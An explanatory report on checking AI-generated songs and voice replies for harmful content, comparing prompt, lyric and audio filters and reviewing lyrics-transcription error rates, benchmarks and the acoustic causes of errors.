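# Checking AI-generated songs and speech when transcripts of the audio are unreliable

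## What is being checked, and why is the written text not enough?

AI music generators turn a short written request into a finished recording with vocals and instruments. Voice models listen to a person talk and answer aloud. The companies behind these systems forbid some outputs, such as hate speech, threats and sexually explicit material. The systems make far more audio than staff could listen to, so the check is usually automatic. Software transcribes the recording, and a text filter, often one the company already had for written content, decides whether the transcript breaks the rules.

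That check depends on an accurate transcript. When drums cover consonants, singers stretch a syllable over several notes, or backing singers come in with different words, the transcription software can leave words out or add words that nobody sang. These errors affect both operators and evaluators. Operators of live services must decide about each track, often within seconds. Evaluators, the researchers and auditors who measure how often a generator produces harmful audio, need an accurate rate over many tracks, and transcription errors can push that rate up or down.

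### One song and one spoken reply

*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a website of the same name where people type a request, listen to songs from two competing generators and vote for the one they prefer. The paper gives "folk song about a cat named Chamomile" as an example request. The platform is a convenient case to follow because its code is public.

The typed request is the *prompt*. Before any generator runs, the site sends the prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model instructed to reject certain kinds of content. If the prompt passes, GPT-4o infers that a folk song about a cat probably has words, and the site chooses generators that can sing. Two of those, SongGen and ACE-Step, need written lyrics, so GPT-4o writes some. The *intended text* is the lyrics or script that a generator receives, or writes for itself, before it makes any sound.

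Then the generator makes the audio, using a method that varies between systems. Lyria 3 uses latent diffusion, according to Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026). The model starts from random noise in a compressed representation of sound and, guided by the text, removes the noise step by step until music remains. In the basic version of this method, the text guides the whole process, but the model never produces the words one by one.

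Last, the track reaches listeners, sometimes in stages. On Suno, one of the best-known song generators, a new song is at first available only by link. The user can then make it public, which puts it on their profile and makes it eligible for homepage playlists.

A service can therefore filter the prompt, the intended text, the audio or the published track. Rejecting a prompt saves generation time, but a prompt rarely contains the words of the song. "A folk song about a cat", for example, doesn't specify any of the lyrics. The intended text contains the lyrics, but a filter has to check the audio itself to examine what the listener will hear. Staff can also check the published track, or listeners can report it, but somebody may have heard the song by then.

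Riffusion's FUZZ models, which Music Arena also supports, generate lyrics and audio jointly, so there is no finished lyric sheet to check beforehand. The prompt doesn't have to be typed text either. Google Cloud invites users, in its *Lyria music generation prompt guide*, to upload up to ten images or PDFs as the starting point for a song.

Older voice systems transcribe the user's question, generate a written answer with a language model and read it aloud with a speech synthesiser, so the complete intended text exists before the first sound. Newer voice models take in sound and produce sound directly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o handled text, images and audio in one neural network and answered speech in about a third of a second on average. OpenAI ran its text classifier on transcripts of the answers and a separate classifier on the voice itself.

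Live speech can't be checked before release, because the listener hears the reply while the model is still producing it. A check has to run as the model speaks and cut the reply off if it finds a problem. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) says that classifiers run during live sessions and can halt a conversation, but it doesn't specify whether they work on a transcript or on the sound. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* offers developers a newer model that listens and speaks at the same time.

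### What the services say they check

*GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate*, from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), documents some of the songs that these filters ought to catch. ADL, a US organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, collected songs that people had made with Suno, many of which had circulated on forums and messaging channels. They included antisemitic songs, some of which made light of the Holocaust; white-supremacist, racist and xenophobic songs, one of them in German; and a song praising the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019. Others made vague death threats or alluded to arson, in one case in the form of a love song. ADL reported that Suno refused openly violent or hateful prompts, but people still made these songs. Because ADL went looking for such material, the collection shows what kinds of harmful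 songs people have made, but not how common they are.

The services' rules cover most of this. Suno's *Community Guidelines*, updated in August 2026, prohibit hate speech, credible threats, terrorism, the promotion of suicide or self-harm, and sexually explicit content. Its *Safety Center* adds that the ban on sexual content applies to audio as well as images. The October 2026 *Music Terms* of ElevenLabs, a voice and music company, forbid customers to generate or publish music that incites violence, promotes hate speech or glorifies sexual violence. Both companies are much less specific about how they find violations.

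Most of the checks they do describe work on text:

- **Stable Audio.** In Stability AI's *Why Was My Prompt Flagged?*, a help page for this music and sound generator, the company explains that it screens prompt text automatically before generation begins. The page deals with the names of real people, whom the generator might otherwise imitate.
- **Music Arena.** GPT-4o screens every prompt for references to copyrighted music, culturally insensitive themes and explicit themes. Kim and colleagues describe this as a check on the prompt. They do not mention a second check on the lyrics that GPT-4o goes on to write.
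- **Lyria.** In Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*, the company tells developers that safety filters check all prompts, and that requests for a specific artist's voice or for copyrighted lyrics are among those it blocks.
- **Suno.** A song may fail to generate if it includes derogatory or defamatory terms, excessive profanity or the names of well-known artists, according to Suno. Since this flag can come before the song exists, it has to work on the prompt or the lyrics.

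Before any of these filters run, Google DeepMind also filters and labels training data so that Lyria is less likely to produce harmful lyrics.

The checks that companies explicitly apply to recordings are mostly meant to detect copying or identify AI-generated audio. Shulman (2026), Suno's chief executive, writes in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* that the company works with Audible Magic, Musixmatch and others to screen uploaded audio and lyrics for unauthorised use of artists' work. Audible Magic says it blocks copyrighted recordings at upload. Google reports in *A new way to express yourself* that it checks Lyria 3's outputs against existing content, but concedes that this approach might not be foolproof. Google also puts an inaudible watermark, SynthID, into every Lyria track, and Shulman announced watermarking for Suno in August 2026. Checks like these can't show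 whether an original song calls for violence.

The public statements are vague about checks for harmful words in the generated sound. Google Cloud says its filters aim to keep offensive content out of generated audio, but its example is a blocked prompt. Google DeepMind lists "safety filtering" among Lyria 3's safeguards without specifying whether it applies to text or sound. Suno mentions automated systems alongside user reports and staff moderation, but doesn't say what those systems take as input. ElevenLabs makes the customer responsible for reviewing output "for clearance" before publishing it.

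If a company's public documents don't mention checking finished songs for harmful words, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't check them, because companies have good reasons to keep the details of their filters private. Some may well transcribe every song they generate. But outsiders can't confirm from these statements that Suno, Google, ElevenLabs or Stability AI routinely does such checks.

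What counts as a violation in one kind of music can be normal in another. Music Arena instructs GPT-4o to reject profanity that would be atypical for the style, so swearing is acceptable in heavy metal but not in a nursery rhyme. Suno, which is open to anyone from the age of 13, objects only to "excessive" profanity, while Google restricts Lyria 3 in its Gemini app to adults. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* commits the company to reviewing possible violations in context, including the purpose of the content. A list of forbidden words cannot implement rules like these. A transcript alone is not much better, because it records the swearing but not the musical style, so the filter needs to get the genre from somewhere else.

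### Where the sound departs from the text

If a generator always sang its written lyrics exactly, a service could do nearly all its checking by filtering that text. Lyria comes close to making this possible because developers can get lyrics without transcribing the audio. According to Google's *Lyria 3.5 で音楽を生成する*, the Japanese edition of the developer documentation, a response includes generated lyrics and song structure as text alongside the audio, and users can also supply their own lyrics. But Google does not promise there that the voice sings those words, and the text can also be a description of the song's structure, which doesn't help a lyrics filter. Google DeepMind reports that Lyria 3 follows prompts involving lyrics more accurately than Lyria 2, but gives no error rate.

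Generators can drop, repeat or add words, and even a small slip can change what a line means. If the lyrics contain "I would never hurt you" and the voice skips "never", the line becomes close to a threat, even though every remaining word was in the approved text. If the generator loops the first five words of "I don't want to live without you" as a hook, the song repeats "I don't want to live". Google, Suno and ElevenLabs give no figures in these documents for how often their systems make such slips.

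Extra words can also appear because the user asked for extra voices. Google Cloud tells users they can request backing singers who echo the main vocal, and one of its sample prompts includes a gospel choir that punctuates a rapper's lines. The prompt specifies what the choir sings about, but the model chooses the exact words.

Spelling is another weak point: different spellings can sound alike, so a filter that works on written words can miss what a listener hears.

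A generated song can contain words that were never in its intended text. Suno lets users upload audio and build songs on it, and speech or singing in the upload can carry over into the result. The intended text, if there is any, covers only what the user typed or the system wrote.

A transcript also leaves out delivery, which can change what a sentence means. "I know where you live" can be a joke between friends or a threat, depending on the tone of voice, and a whisper or a laugh can make a neutral sentence sexual or mocking. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech from GPT-4o partly because such content may be more evocative or harmful when spoken than when written. It also acknowledged that generated audio can contain things that text does not capture, such as background noises and sound effects. Even a perfect transcript would leave these out, so better transcription solves only part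 of the problem.

### From sound back to text

*Automatic speech recognition*, or ASR, is software that turns recorded speech into text. Roughly, it cuts the recording into very short slices, measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch, and uses a neural network to find the most probable sequence of words. The network uses both what speech sounds are like and which words tend to follow each other. It relies mostly on the sounds when the audio is clear, but when the audio is poor it relies more on the word patterns and fills in something plausible, so it can produce fluent sentences that nobody said. Words in a transcript that correspond to nothing in the audio are called *hallucinated text*.

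*Lyrics transcription* is the same task for singing, usually with instruments playing. A *transcribe-then-filter pipeline* transcribes the audio with one program, then uses a second, a text classifier, to label the transcript as acceptable or not. This design is practical because text classifiers are mature and need little computing power, and because a moderator can see why the system blocked a song by reading the offending line. Its weakness is that the classifier has only the transcript as input, so it cannot recover words the transcriber missed, and it treats words the transcriber invented like any others.

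Singing is harder to transcribe than speech, partly because of the accompaniment. Instruments occupy the same pitches as the voice, and a cymbal has much the same hiss as an "s". In lyrics transcription, *polyphony* usually means a voice over accompaniment, though musicians reserve the word for music with several independent melodies.

*Melisma* is the singing of one syllable over several notes, as in the long "Glo-" of "Gloria" in the carol "Angels We Have Heard on High." A speaker says that syllable in a fraction of a second, so an ASR system trained on speech has had few examples of vowels that last several seconds and change pitch a dozen times.

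*Layered vocals* are two or more voices at once, such as harmonies, backing singers or a doubled lead line. If the voices sing the same words slightly out of step, the consonants blur. If they sing different words, no single line of text is correct, and the transcriber either follows one voice or mixes them up. *Vocables* are sung sounds that are not words, like "ooh" and "la", and a transcriber may leave them out, spell them or turn them into real words.

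One song can contain most of this. Google Cloud's gospel prompt also specifies rich choral harmonies over drums and brass, and soft hums behind the rapper in a quieter passage. Another example is a duet between a man singing in English and a woman singing in French. Anyone can now generate music like this from a one-paragraph description, though it used to require a studio and a budget.

The obvious first remedy is *source separation*, in which software splits a finished recording into parts, typically vocals, drums, bass and everything else, so that the transcriber can work on the voice alone. These parts are estimates, so some of the drums stay in the vocal part and some of the voice is lost to the drum part. The original vocal track from before the mix, called the *vocal stem*, would avoid this problem, but a generator that produces the whole song in one go doesn't create one.

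Audio can also be checked without a transcript. A *direct audio classifier* labels the sound itself, for instance as sexual or threatening. An *audio-language model* is a language model that takes audio as input and can answer questions about it, including whether a song breaks a given rule. Either of these, or a text classifier run on a transcript, can serve as a *guardrail model*, which is a separate model that checks whether an input or output breaks a policy.

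### Counting the errors

Researchers measure transcripts by *word error rate*, or WER:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the correct text. To count them, a program lines up the transcript with the correct text in the way that needs the fewest changes. Suppose a singer sings "I will wait for you tonight" and the software writes "I will hate you tonight":

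| Correct text | I | will | wait | for | you | tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | I | will | hate | – | you | tonight |
| Error | | | substitution | deletion | | |

One substitution and one deletion in six words give a word error rate (WER) of (1 + 1 + 0) / 6, or 33%, but the meaning is reversed.

Now suppose the software had written "I'll wait for you tonight". Many scoring programs expand contractions before they count errors, but one that didn't would count "I'll" as a substitution for "I" and the missing "will" as a deletion. The WER would again be 33%, even though this transcript is harmless. WER counts every word the same, which works well for subtitles but poorly for moderation.

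WER can also exceed 100%. If a singer sings two words before a long guitar solo, and the software transcribes both correctly but then hallucinates five more during the solo, the WER is 250%. A few songs with a lot of hallucinated text can therefore make a collection's average WER very high even when most of the transcripts are usable.

Two other numbers describe the filter at the end of the pipeline. *Sensitivity* is the share of violating items that the filter flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable items that it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 songs break the rules. If the filter flags 40 of those 50, its sensitivity is 80%. If it also flags 19 of the 950 acceptable songs, its false positive rate is only 2%, but nearly a third of the 59 flagged songs are acceptable. No formula converts WER into either number, because both depend on which words were transcribed incorrectly.

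The "correct text" in the formula also needs care when the song is generated. It has to be what the voice actually sang, and a person has to listen to find that out. Evaluators are tempted to skip this work because a lyric sheet is often already available. Suppose the lyrics are "Chamomile sleeps by the fire", the generator sings only "Chamomile sleeps", and the software transcribes those two words perfectly. WER is 0% measured against the singing but 60% measured against the lyric sheet, because the three words the generator left out are counted as transcription errors.

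## How accurate is lyrics transcription now?

In a January 2026 comparison, the best system made about one error per eight words on whole English songs with accompaniment. On clean recordings of people reading aloud, every system tested made fewer than one error per thirty words.

Both results come from the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen team tested its own speech recogniser against five others. In the song test, the team gave each system an entire song as a single input. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, had a word error rate (WER) of 12.2%. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the larger of the team's two new recognisers, had 14.6%, and GPT-4o-Transcribe, OpenAI's transcription model, had 30.7%. Whisper large-v3, an open OpenAI model that many researchers use as their starting point, did so badly on whole songs that the team gave it no score.

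The table compares these results with the same systems' scores on other material. The Chinese columns use character error rate, which applies the WER formula to characters, because written Chinese has no spaces between words. The singing column gives the lowest and highest scores across four test sets.

| System | Read English speech | Whole English songs | Chinese singing, no instruments | Whole Chinese songs |
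|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.9% | 12.2% | 6.5–20.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 1.6% | 14.6% | 3.1–8.5% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o-Transcribe | 1.4% | 30.7% | 7.9–32.8% | 34.9% |
| Doubao-ASR | 2.8% | 33.5% | 3.8–9.0% | 24.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.5% | no usable result | 9.5–13.8% | no usable result |
| Fun-ASR-MLT-Nano | 1.7% | no usable result | 3.0–9.4% | no usable result |

A recogniser's accuracy on speech is a poor predictor of its accuracy on songs. GPT-4o-Transcribe and Whisper have the two lowest error rates on read English, but one gets nearly a third of the words in English songs wrong and the other has no usable result. An operator who chose a recogniser by its speech score could end up with one of the worst for transcribing songs.

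The table doesn't show how much singing and accompaniment each add to the error rate on English songs, because the unaccompanied recordings are all Chinese. Within Chinese, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 2.4% on one set of read speech, 3.1% to 8.5% on unaccompanied singing and 13.9% on whole songs, which is nearly as high as its 16.2% on a set of extremely noisy Mandarin speech. The gap between unaccompanied singing and whole songs may not be due to accompaniment alone, because the whole songs are also much longer and have different performers.

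The Qwen team has not published its whole-song test set, so outsiders can't rerun the test. The report doesn't give the number of songs, their genres or who transcribed the lyrics. Qwen's model came second on the English songs, so the team probably didn't choose them to favor it, but that is only weak evidence that they resemble the songs people generate with Suno.

Google and OpenAI have also released stronger general-purpose models since the ones in the table, and the best achievable error rate on whole songs may now be well below 12%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is still in practical use, though. *CAST* (2026), published in November, describes a working captioning system for entertainment television that transcribes with Whisper large-v3 but uses Gemini 2.5 Pro's text for segments it tags as containing lyrics.

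Newer results on unaccompanied singing are better still, at least on easy recordings. Opencpop, one of the four singing sets, contains high-quality Chinese pop recordings made for building singing synthesisers. The recogniser in *FireRedASR2S* (2026) reached an error rate of 1.1% on it in March, against 3.1% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Progress is slower on PopCS, a harder Chinese set. *VocalParse* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-ASR on about 2,000 hours of Mandarin singing to transcribe both melody and words. The resulting model had an error rate of 8.2% on PopCS, only slightly lower than the original recogniser's 8.5%.

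### Other recognisers and other languages

In *HeartMuLa*, Xie, Yin and colleagues (2026) present an open song generator and a lyrics recogniser, HeartTranscriptor. They tested the recogniser against several others on two collections. One, from *SongPrep* (2025), has 100 whole songs in English and 100 in Chinese. The other, their own, has 200 clips of under 30 seconds in each of five languages. They ran source separation on all the audio first, so the scores are for isolated vocals and don't apply to full mixes. English and Spanish scores are word error rates, and the rest are character error rates.

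| Recogniser | English songs | Chinese songs | English clips | Chinese clips | Korean clips | Japanese clips | Spanish clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 39.8% | 37.2% | 21.4% | 33.2% | 16.5% | 21.5% | 28.0% |
| SongPrep | 34.6% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 16.7% | – | – | – |
| FireRedASR-llm | – | – | 32.7% | 16.8% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-Omni-Captioner | – | – | 26.1% | 20.5% | 23.9% | 28.0% | 23.2% |
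| HeartTranscriptor | 28.2% | 14.4% | 18.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% | 18.0% | 21.5% |

HeartTranscriptor is Whisper Medium after further training on about 100,000 songs. That training reduced its error rate on the whole English songs from 47.0% to 28.2%. HeartTranscriptor also beats the larger Whisper large-v3 in every column, so training on singing matters more here than model size.

But HeartTranscriptor's 28.2% error rate is about twice what Qwen3-ASR-1.7B scored on whole English songs, even though those songs included the accompaniment. The two scores don't show which model is more accurate, because the teams tested on different songs. Error rates depend so much on the choice of songs that only scores from the same collection can be ranked against each other.

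Transcription is less accurate for languages with little singing data. *Automatic Lyric Transcription for Greek Songs* (Frangiadaki, Damianos and colleagues, 2026) introduces what it describes as the first benchmark for sung Greek. As released, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 53.6% on this benchmark. Training it on Greek read speech and then on Greek singing reduced the WER to 27.2%.

The conditions in that test were favourable. The clips lasted about four seconds on average, and the researchers had separated the vocals from the instruments and removed clips whose lyrics lined up poorly with the sound. Even so, the best model got more than a quarter of the words wrong, and a version trained and tested on full mixes got a third wrong. Song generators can sing in many languages, and an operator who runs an unadapted recogniser on all of them should expect the scores for some to be closer to the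 53.6% than to the scores for English.

### When the software guesses the wrong language

Many recognisers first predict the language of the audio and then transcribe in that language. In *Lyrics Transcription for Humans*, Cífka, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) measured how much a wrong prediction reduces transcription accuracy. They work at AudioShake, which sells music separation and transcription. Their benchmark, Jam-ALT, contains 79 songs in English, Spanish, German and French, with accompaniment.

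Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 37.8% when it guessed the language and 27.9% when the researchers supplied it. German accounts for most of the difference:

| | Language guessed | Language supplied |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.8% | 39.7% |
| Spanish | 25.8% | 21.9% |
| German | 54.5% | 19.9% |
| French | 27.7% | 27.1% |

When the recogniser used the right language, German went from the worst of the four languages to the best. A recogniser that mistakes a German song for an English one transcribes the German sounds as English words, and nearly every word is wrong. A text filter checking that transcript would miss a German hate song like the one ADL collected.

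Guessing the language wrong doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. Whisper large-v3 gained only about three points on the same benchmark when it was told the language. Researchers at the streaming service Deezer ran a similar test on two other recognisers, using songs in nine languages, and found that giving them the correct language did not consistently improve the transcripts.

Language identification has also improved. The Qwen team reports that Qwen3-ASR-1.7B identified the language of speech recordings correctly in 97.9% of cases, compared with 94.1% for Whisper large-v3. The team gives no corresponding figure for songs.

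Developers who prepare training data can leave out songs that are hard to transcribe. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that identifies the language from the isolated vocals, sends the song to a recogniser suited to that language, and leaves the song out of lyrics annotation if the identification is uncertain. A safety check can't skip songs this way, because the skipped songs would reach listeners unchecked. A service that has the intended text can tell the recogniser which language to use, but this helps less with a duet in English and French, where any single language label is wrong for one of the singers.

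Jam-ALT's other scores are now mainly of historical interest. AudioShake's commercial system had the lowest WER, 16.1%, on a benchmark that the company's researchers had designed. Among the freely available models, the newer Whisper large-v3 had a higher WER (32.6%) than large-v2 (27.9%) when both were given the language. On the English songs, Whisper large-v3 had a poor WER of 36.4%. Since it could be scored there, the Qwen team's blank entry for the same model probably reflects the songs the team used, or the way it ran Whisper on long recordings, as well as the model itself.

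### Songs that a machine sang

Nearly all of these scores come from recordings of human singers. *Double Entendre* (Frohmann, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Deezer researchers, is an exception. The researchers wanted to detect AI-written lyrics and needed songs whose words they knew. They pasted 3,535 lyrics written by language models into Suno v3.5, each with a genre, and compared the resulting songs with 3,655 human recordings. They also used Suno to generate songs from the human-written lyrics.

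The Whisper models transcribed the Suno songs slightly better than the human recordings. More predictable lyrics from language models could explain this, but the voice may matter too, because error rates were often among the lowest on Suno versions of human-written lyrics. Frohmann and colleagues suggest that the generated singing may be clearer or more consistently enunciated than some human singing. They show the error rates only in a chart, without the numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

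This is some evidence that generated singing isn't inherently harder to transcribe, but the test was narrow. The researchers specified only a genre for Suno to follow, whereas a user can also ask for a choir, a whisper or loud, dense guitars. Suno v3.5 is also an old version; Xie and colleagues were already comparing their generator with v4.5 in January 2026. Suno also refused to generate a few of the songs with human-written lyrics. If its filter blocked them for their content, the test left out some of the songs that matter most for safety.

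The error rates also include Suno's mistakes in singing the lyrics, because Frohmann and colleagues compared the transcripts with the lyrics they had given to Suno. In a companion paper, *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts*, Frohmann, Epure and colleagues (2025) describe a further 260 songs from Udio, another generator. They set Udio's "lyrics strength" to 100% so that it would sing the words without major changes. Udio presumably changes the words more at lower settings.

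Xie and colleagues' results show how much of a measured error can come from the generator. On English songs by their own generator, the phoneme error rate (which counts wrong speech sounds instead of wrong words) fell from 18.3% after the first phase of training to 10.1% after the second and 6.9% after the third. It fell because the generator had learned to sing more intelligibly; in the last phase, the researchers trained it partly on examples they had chosen for low phoneme error. Companies have a commercial reason to do the same, since customers want to hear their lyrics. Clearer singing would also make safety checks easier, except when a user wants the words to be hard to make out.

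### What an average hides

Two recognisers can have the same average word error rate (WER) even if one of them fails completely on some songs. For example, over ten songs of equal length, one recogniser might get 5% of the words wrong in nine songs and 100% in the tenth, while another gets 14.5% wrong in every song. Both average 14.5%, but the first gives a text filter nine nearly perfect transcripts and one with no correct words.

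Real results look at least partly like the first case. Cífka and colleagues found some songs with error rates so extreme that they left them off their chart to keep it legible, though these songs still raised the averages. In the transcripts, they saw that Whisper tended to omit parts of the lyrics, often the entire song, and write generic or irrelevant text instead. Whisper's output also varied a good deal between runs, so they averaged its scores over five runs. A service that transcribes each song only once can't average out this variation.

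Runaway repetition inflates the average word error rate (WER). *CMI-Bench* (2025), which tests how well audio-language models follow instructions about music, reports a WER of 115.7% for Qwen-Audio on lyrics. In some songs, the singer repeated a word two or three times and the model then kept writing that word without stopping. Without those songs, its WER was 50%. Neither figure describes a typical transcript, because 115.7% makes the model look useless on every song and 50% excludes the songs on which it was useless.

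Researchers handle such failures differently, which makes their averages harder to compare. Xie and colleagues dropped outputs with an error rate above 300% before computing Qwen3-Omni-Captioner's scores. The Qwen team left whole table cells blank. Both choices are reasonable for comparing recognisers, but an operator needs to know how often a transcript fails completely and can't tell from these averages.

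None of these tests specifically measures accuracy on hateful, threatening or sexual lyrics. Jam-ALT has 79 songs instead of 80 because Cífka and colleagues removed a French song with potentially harmful content. That is sensible for a public dataset, but the benchmark therefore excludes the kind of song a safety filter is supposed to catch.

### How correct are the correct lyrics?

Every WER depends on a reference text, and for songs that text is often unreliable. Cífka and colleagues built Jam-ALT by revising the existing JamendoLyrics dataset. One annotator corrected each song's lyrics against the recording, and two others reviewed the result. When the researchers treated the old lyrics as a recogniser's output and scored them against the new ones, the WER was 11.1% overall, with 14.4% for English, 14.0% for Spanish, 10.3% for French and 5.0% for German.

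So a set of lyrics that several research groups had used to test recognisers differed from a careful revision by nearly as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from the Qwen team's references. A lyric sheet from a website or an old dataset can therefore be wrong in about one word in nine. This figure doesn't measure how often people disagree when they transcribe independently, because the annotators had the old version in front of them and set out to fix it. Two people working independently with the same instructions might agree more closely, or less.

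The recognisers' scores changed less. Replacing the old lyrics with the new ones lowered WER by 1.7 points on average, and the ranking of the systems stayed mostly the same. AudioShake's system improved more than most, from 19.4% to 16.1%. Comparisons within one test are therefore fairly reliable even with imperfect references, as long as the gaps are wide. On the Qwen team's English songs, the gap between 12.2% and 30.7% is surely real, but the one between 12.2% and 14.6% might not hold if the lyrics were carefully revised.

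Cífka and colleagues suspect many of their corrections involved singing that is hard to make out, or backing vocals that earlier transcribers had left out. In one French song, for example, the old lyrics omit the backing singers, who echo the lead line by line. A recogniser that transcribed those echoes correctly would have lost points for inserting words. *Exploiting Music Source Separation for Automatic Lyrics Transcription with Whisper* (2025) describes Jam-ALT as the first whole-song dataset to transcribe backing vocals and vocables consistently. Software may therefore score better on older whole-song collections if it ignores the backing singers, even though a safety check needs their words as much as the lead singer's.

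Lyrics from the web need similar repairs. *SongPrep* trained its recogniser on songs and lyrics collected online, after running Whisper on the audio and discarding any lyrics that differed from Whisper's transcript by 70% or more. In the remaining lyrics, it kept the written words where the two versions had different words in the same place, but followed Whisper where one version had words that the other lacked. This treats the written lyrics as more reliable for spelling and Whisper, despite its errors, as more reliable for whether a word was sung.

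## What do accompaniment, stretched syllables and layered voices do to a transcript?

An overall error rate doesn't show what in a song causes the errors. To find out how many come from the instruments, researchers have to transcribe the same singing with and without them, which is rarely possible because few artists publish their vocals as a separate track. Jaza Syed and colleagues did this in *Exploiting Music Source Separation for Automatic Lyrics Transcription with Whisper* with songs from MUSDB18, a public collection that includes the original vocal tracks. They wrote transcripts for 39 of its English songs, including backing vocals and sung sounds that aren't words, and published them as MUSDB-ALT.

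### Accompaniment

The researchers cut the songs into passages of up to 30 seconds and ran Whisper large-v2 on each passage twice, once with the full mix and once with only the vocal stem.

| Errors per 100 sung words | Full mix | Vocal stem |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| Deleted | 12.3 | 7.8 |
| Inserted | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| All errors (WER) | 23.6 | 14.2 |

Removing the instruments eliminated about 9 errors per 100 words and left about 14, so even perfect source separation would have left most of Whisper's errors in place. The accompaniment mainly made Whisper miss or replace words and had little effect on the number of extra words. Whisper large-v2 is an old model, and a newer recogniser would probably make fewer errors on both versions, perhaps in different proportions.

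Music interferes with a voice more than most noise does because a band plays in the singer's key and to the singer's beat, while noise such as traffic is unrelated to what a speaker is saying. A guitar chord tends to share frequencies with the note the singer is holding, and a snare drum often lands on a stressed syllable. Gupta, Yılmaz and Li (2019), in *Automatic Lyrics Alignment and Transcription in Polyphonic Music*, describe this overlap and note that the balance between voice and instruments depends on the genre. In metal, loud, distorted guitars accompany relatively soft vocals, while in pop and country the vocals are more prominent.

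People also have trouble making out the words in the same music. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Schultz and Huron in which listeners identified 71.7% of the words in excerpts from 12 genres. They identified close to 100% of the words in pop excerpts and none in death metal excerpts.

Accompaniment also makes a recogniser depend more on context. When Syed and colleagues cut the same songs into much shorter pieces, averaging under five seconds, the WER rose from 23.6% to 28.6% on the full mix, but only from 14.2% to 14.9% on the vocal stem. Whisper can transcribe a single line of clear vocals almost as well as a whole verse, but it relies on the surrounding lines to infer likely words when instruments obscure the voice. This presumably works best for predictable lyrics, and less well for a word that the context makes unlikely, such as a slur in an otherwise ordinary love song.

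### Long syllables and moving pitch

Some of the errors on the vocal stems involve backing singers, but even a single voice is harder to understand in song than in speech. In Collister and Huron's *Comparison of Word Intelligibility in Spoken and Sung Phrases* (2008), 20 listeners misheard about a quarter of the words that three trained vocalists each sang solo and unaccompanied, roughly seven times as many as in speech. Three-quarters of the listeners' mistakes involved consonants.

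Singers lengthen a syllable almost entirely by lengthening its vowel, which makes the consonants harder to make out. If a singer holds "night" for two seconds, the "n" and the "t" last about as long as they do in speech, so nearly all of the sound is vowel. Singers may also soften consonants to keep a melody smooth. Kruspe (2024) adds in *More than words* that singers change the pronunciation of some words to suit the music and vary their loudness more than speakers do.

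High notes can make vowels hard to tell apart. A vowel gets its character from the overtones that the mouth and throat make louder. On a very high note, the overtones are so far apart that there may be none at the frequencies that distinguish the vowel, so "beat" can sound like "bet".

A melisma, in which one syllable is sung over several notes, contains as much pitch movement as speech normally spreads over several syllables. A recogniser may therefore split the sung syllable into several, or fail to connect the beginning of a word with an ending that comes seconds later.

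*PDAugment* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compared 10,000 spoken sentences with 10,000 sung ones. In speech, the longest syllable in a sentence lasted on average 0.44 seconds more than the shortest, while in singing the difference was 2.40 seconds. The range of pitch differed much less, at 12.7 semitones in speech and 14.6 in singing (a semitone is the distance between neighbouring piano keys). But a speaker's pitch slides within a syllable, while a singer usually holds a note and then moves to the next.

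The researchers then tested whether these differences matter to a recogniser. They trained one on recordings of singing plus 960 hours of people reading aloud, and altered the reading to make it more like song. One alteration stretched or shortened each syllable to the length of a note from a real pop melody, and another moved the syllable to the note's pitch. They tested the results on unaccompanied karaoke recordings:

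| Read speech used in training | WER on singing |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.5% |
| Syllable length altered | 13.4% |
| Pitch altered | 13.8% |
| Both altered | 9.8% |

Altering only length or only pitch removed about a third of the errors, and altering both removed about half. Length and pitch therefore seem to matter about equally, even though singing and speech differ much more in syllable length than in pitch range. The alterations also had to be realistic, since random changes to length and pitch gave a WER of 17.6%, not much better than with unaltered speech.

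This evidence is indirect, because it shows how much training on altered speech improves a recogniser, not how many errors a long or high note causes in a given song. It also doesn't isolate the effect of melisma, where one syllable is sung over several notes. Zhang and colleagues gave a syllable more than one note only when the lengths would otherwise have been badly mismatched, and they didn't test those syllables separately.

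An older experiment tested the effect of long vowels alone. Tsai, Tuan and Lee (2018), in *Transcribing Lyrics from Commercial Song Audio*, used a recogniser with a pronunciation dictionary that listed each word as a sequence of speech sounds. They added versions in which any vowel could occur twice in a row, so "apple", with two vowels, had four pronunciations. The WER fell from 80.4% to 77.1%. Making the recogniser more likely to stay on a vowel, instead of moving to the next sound, lowered it by another half a point. The gain is small, but it shows that vowel length alone caused some errors. The recogniser was so inaccurate that the results are weak evidence about current ones.

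*SongTrans* (2024) provides more direct evidence about melisma. It used a forced aligner, a tool that takes a recording and its correct words and works out when each word occurs. The aligner was built for speech and tended to label melisma as silence, so the researchers had to merge the mislabelled sections back into the preceding sound. The aligner made this mistake even with the correct words, so a recogniser without them could well make it too.

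Melisma makes words harder for people to recognise, too. In *Music and Lyrics Interactions and their Influence on Recognition of Sung Words* (Johnson, Huron and Collister, 2014), 27 people listened to short phrases by solo singers and understood words less well when one syllable was sung over several notes.

None of these studies measures how melisma alone affects recognition software. That would require recording a singer performing the same words twice, once with a single held note on a syllable and once with several notes lasting the same total time, and transcribing both. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of the WER on a gospel or R&B song comes from melisma and how much from long vowels in general.

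### What the wrong words look like

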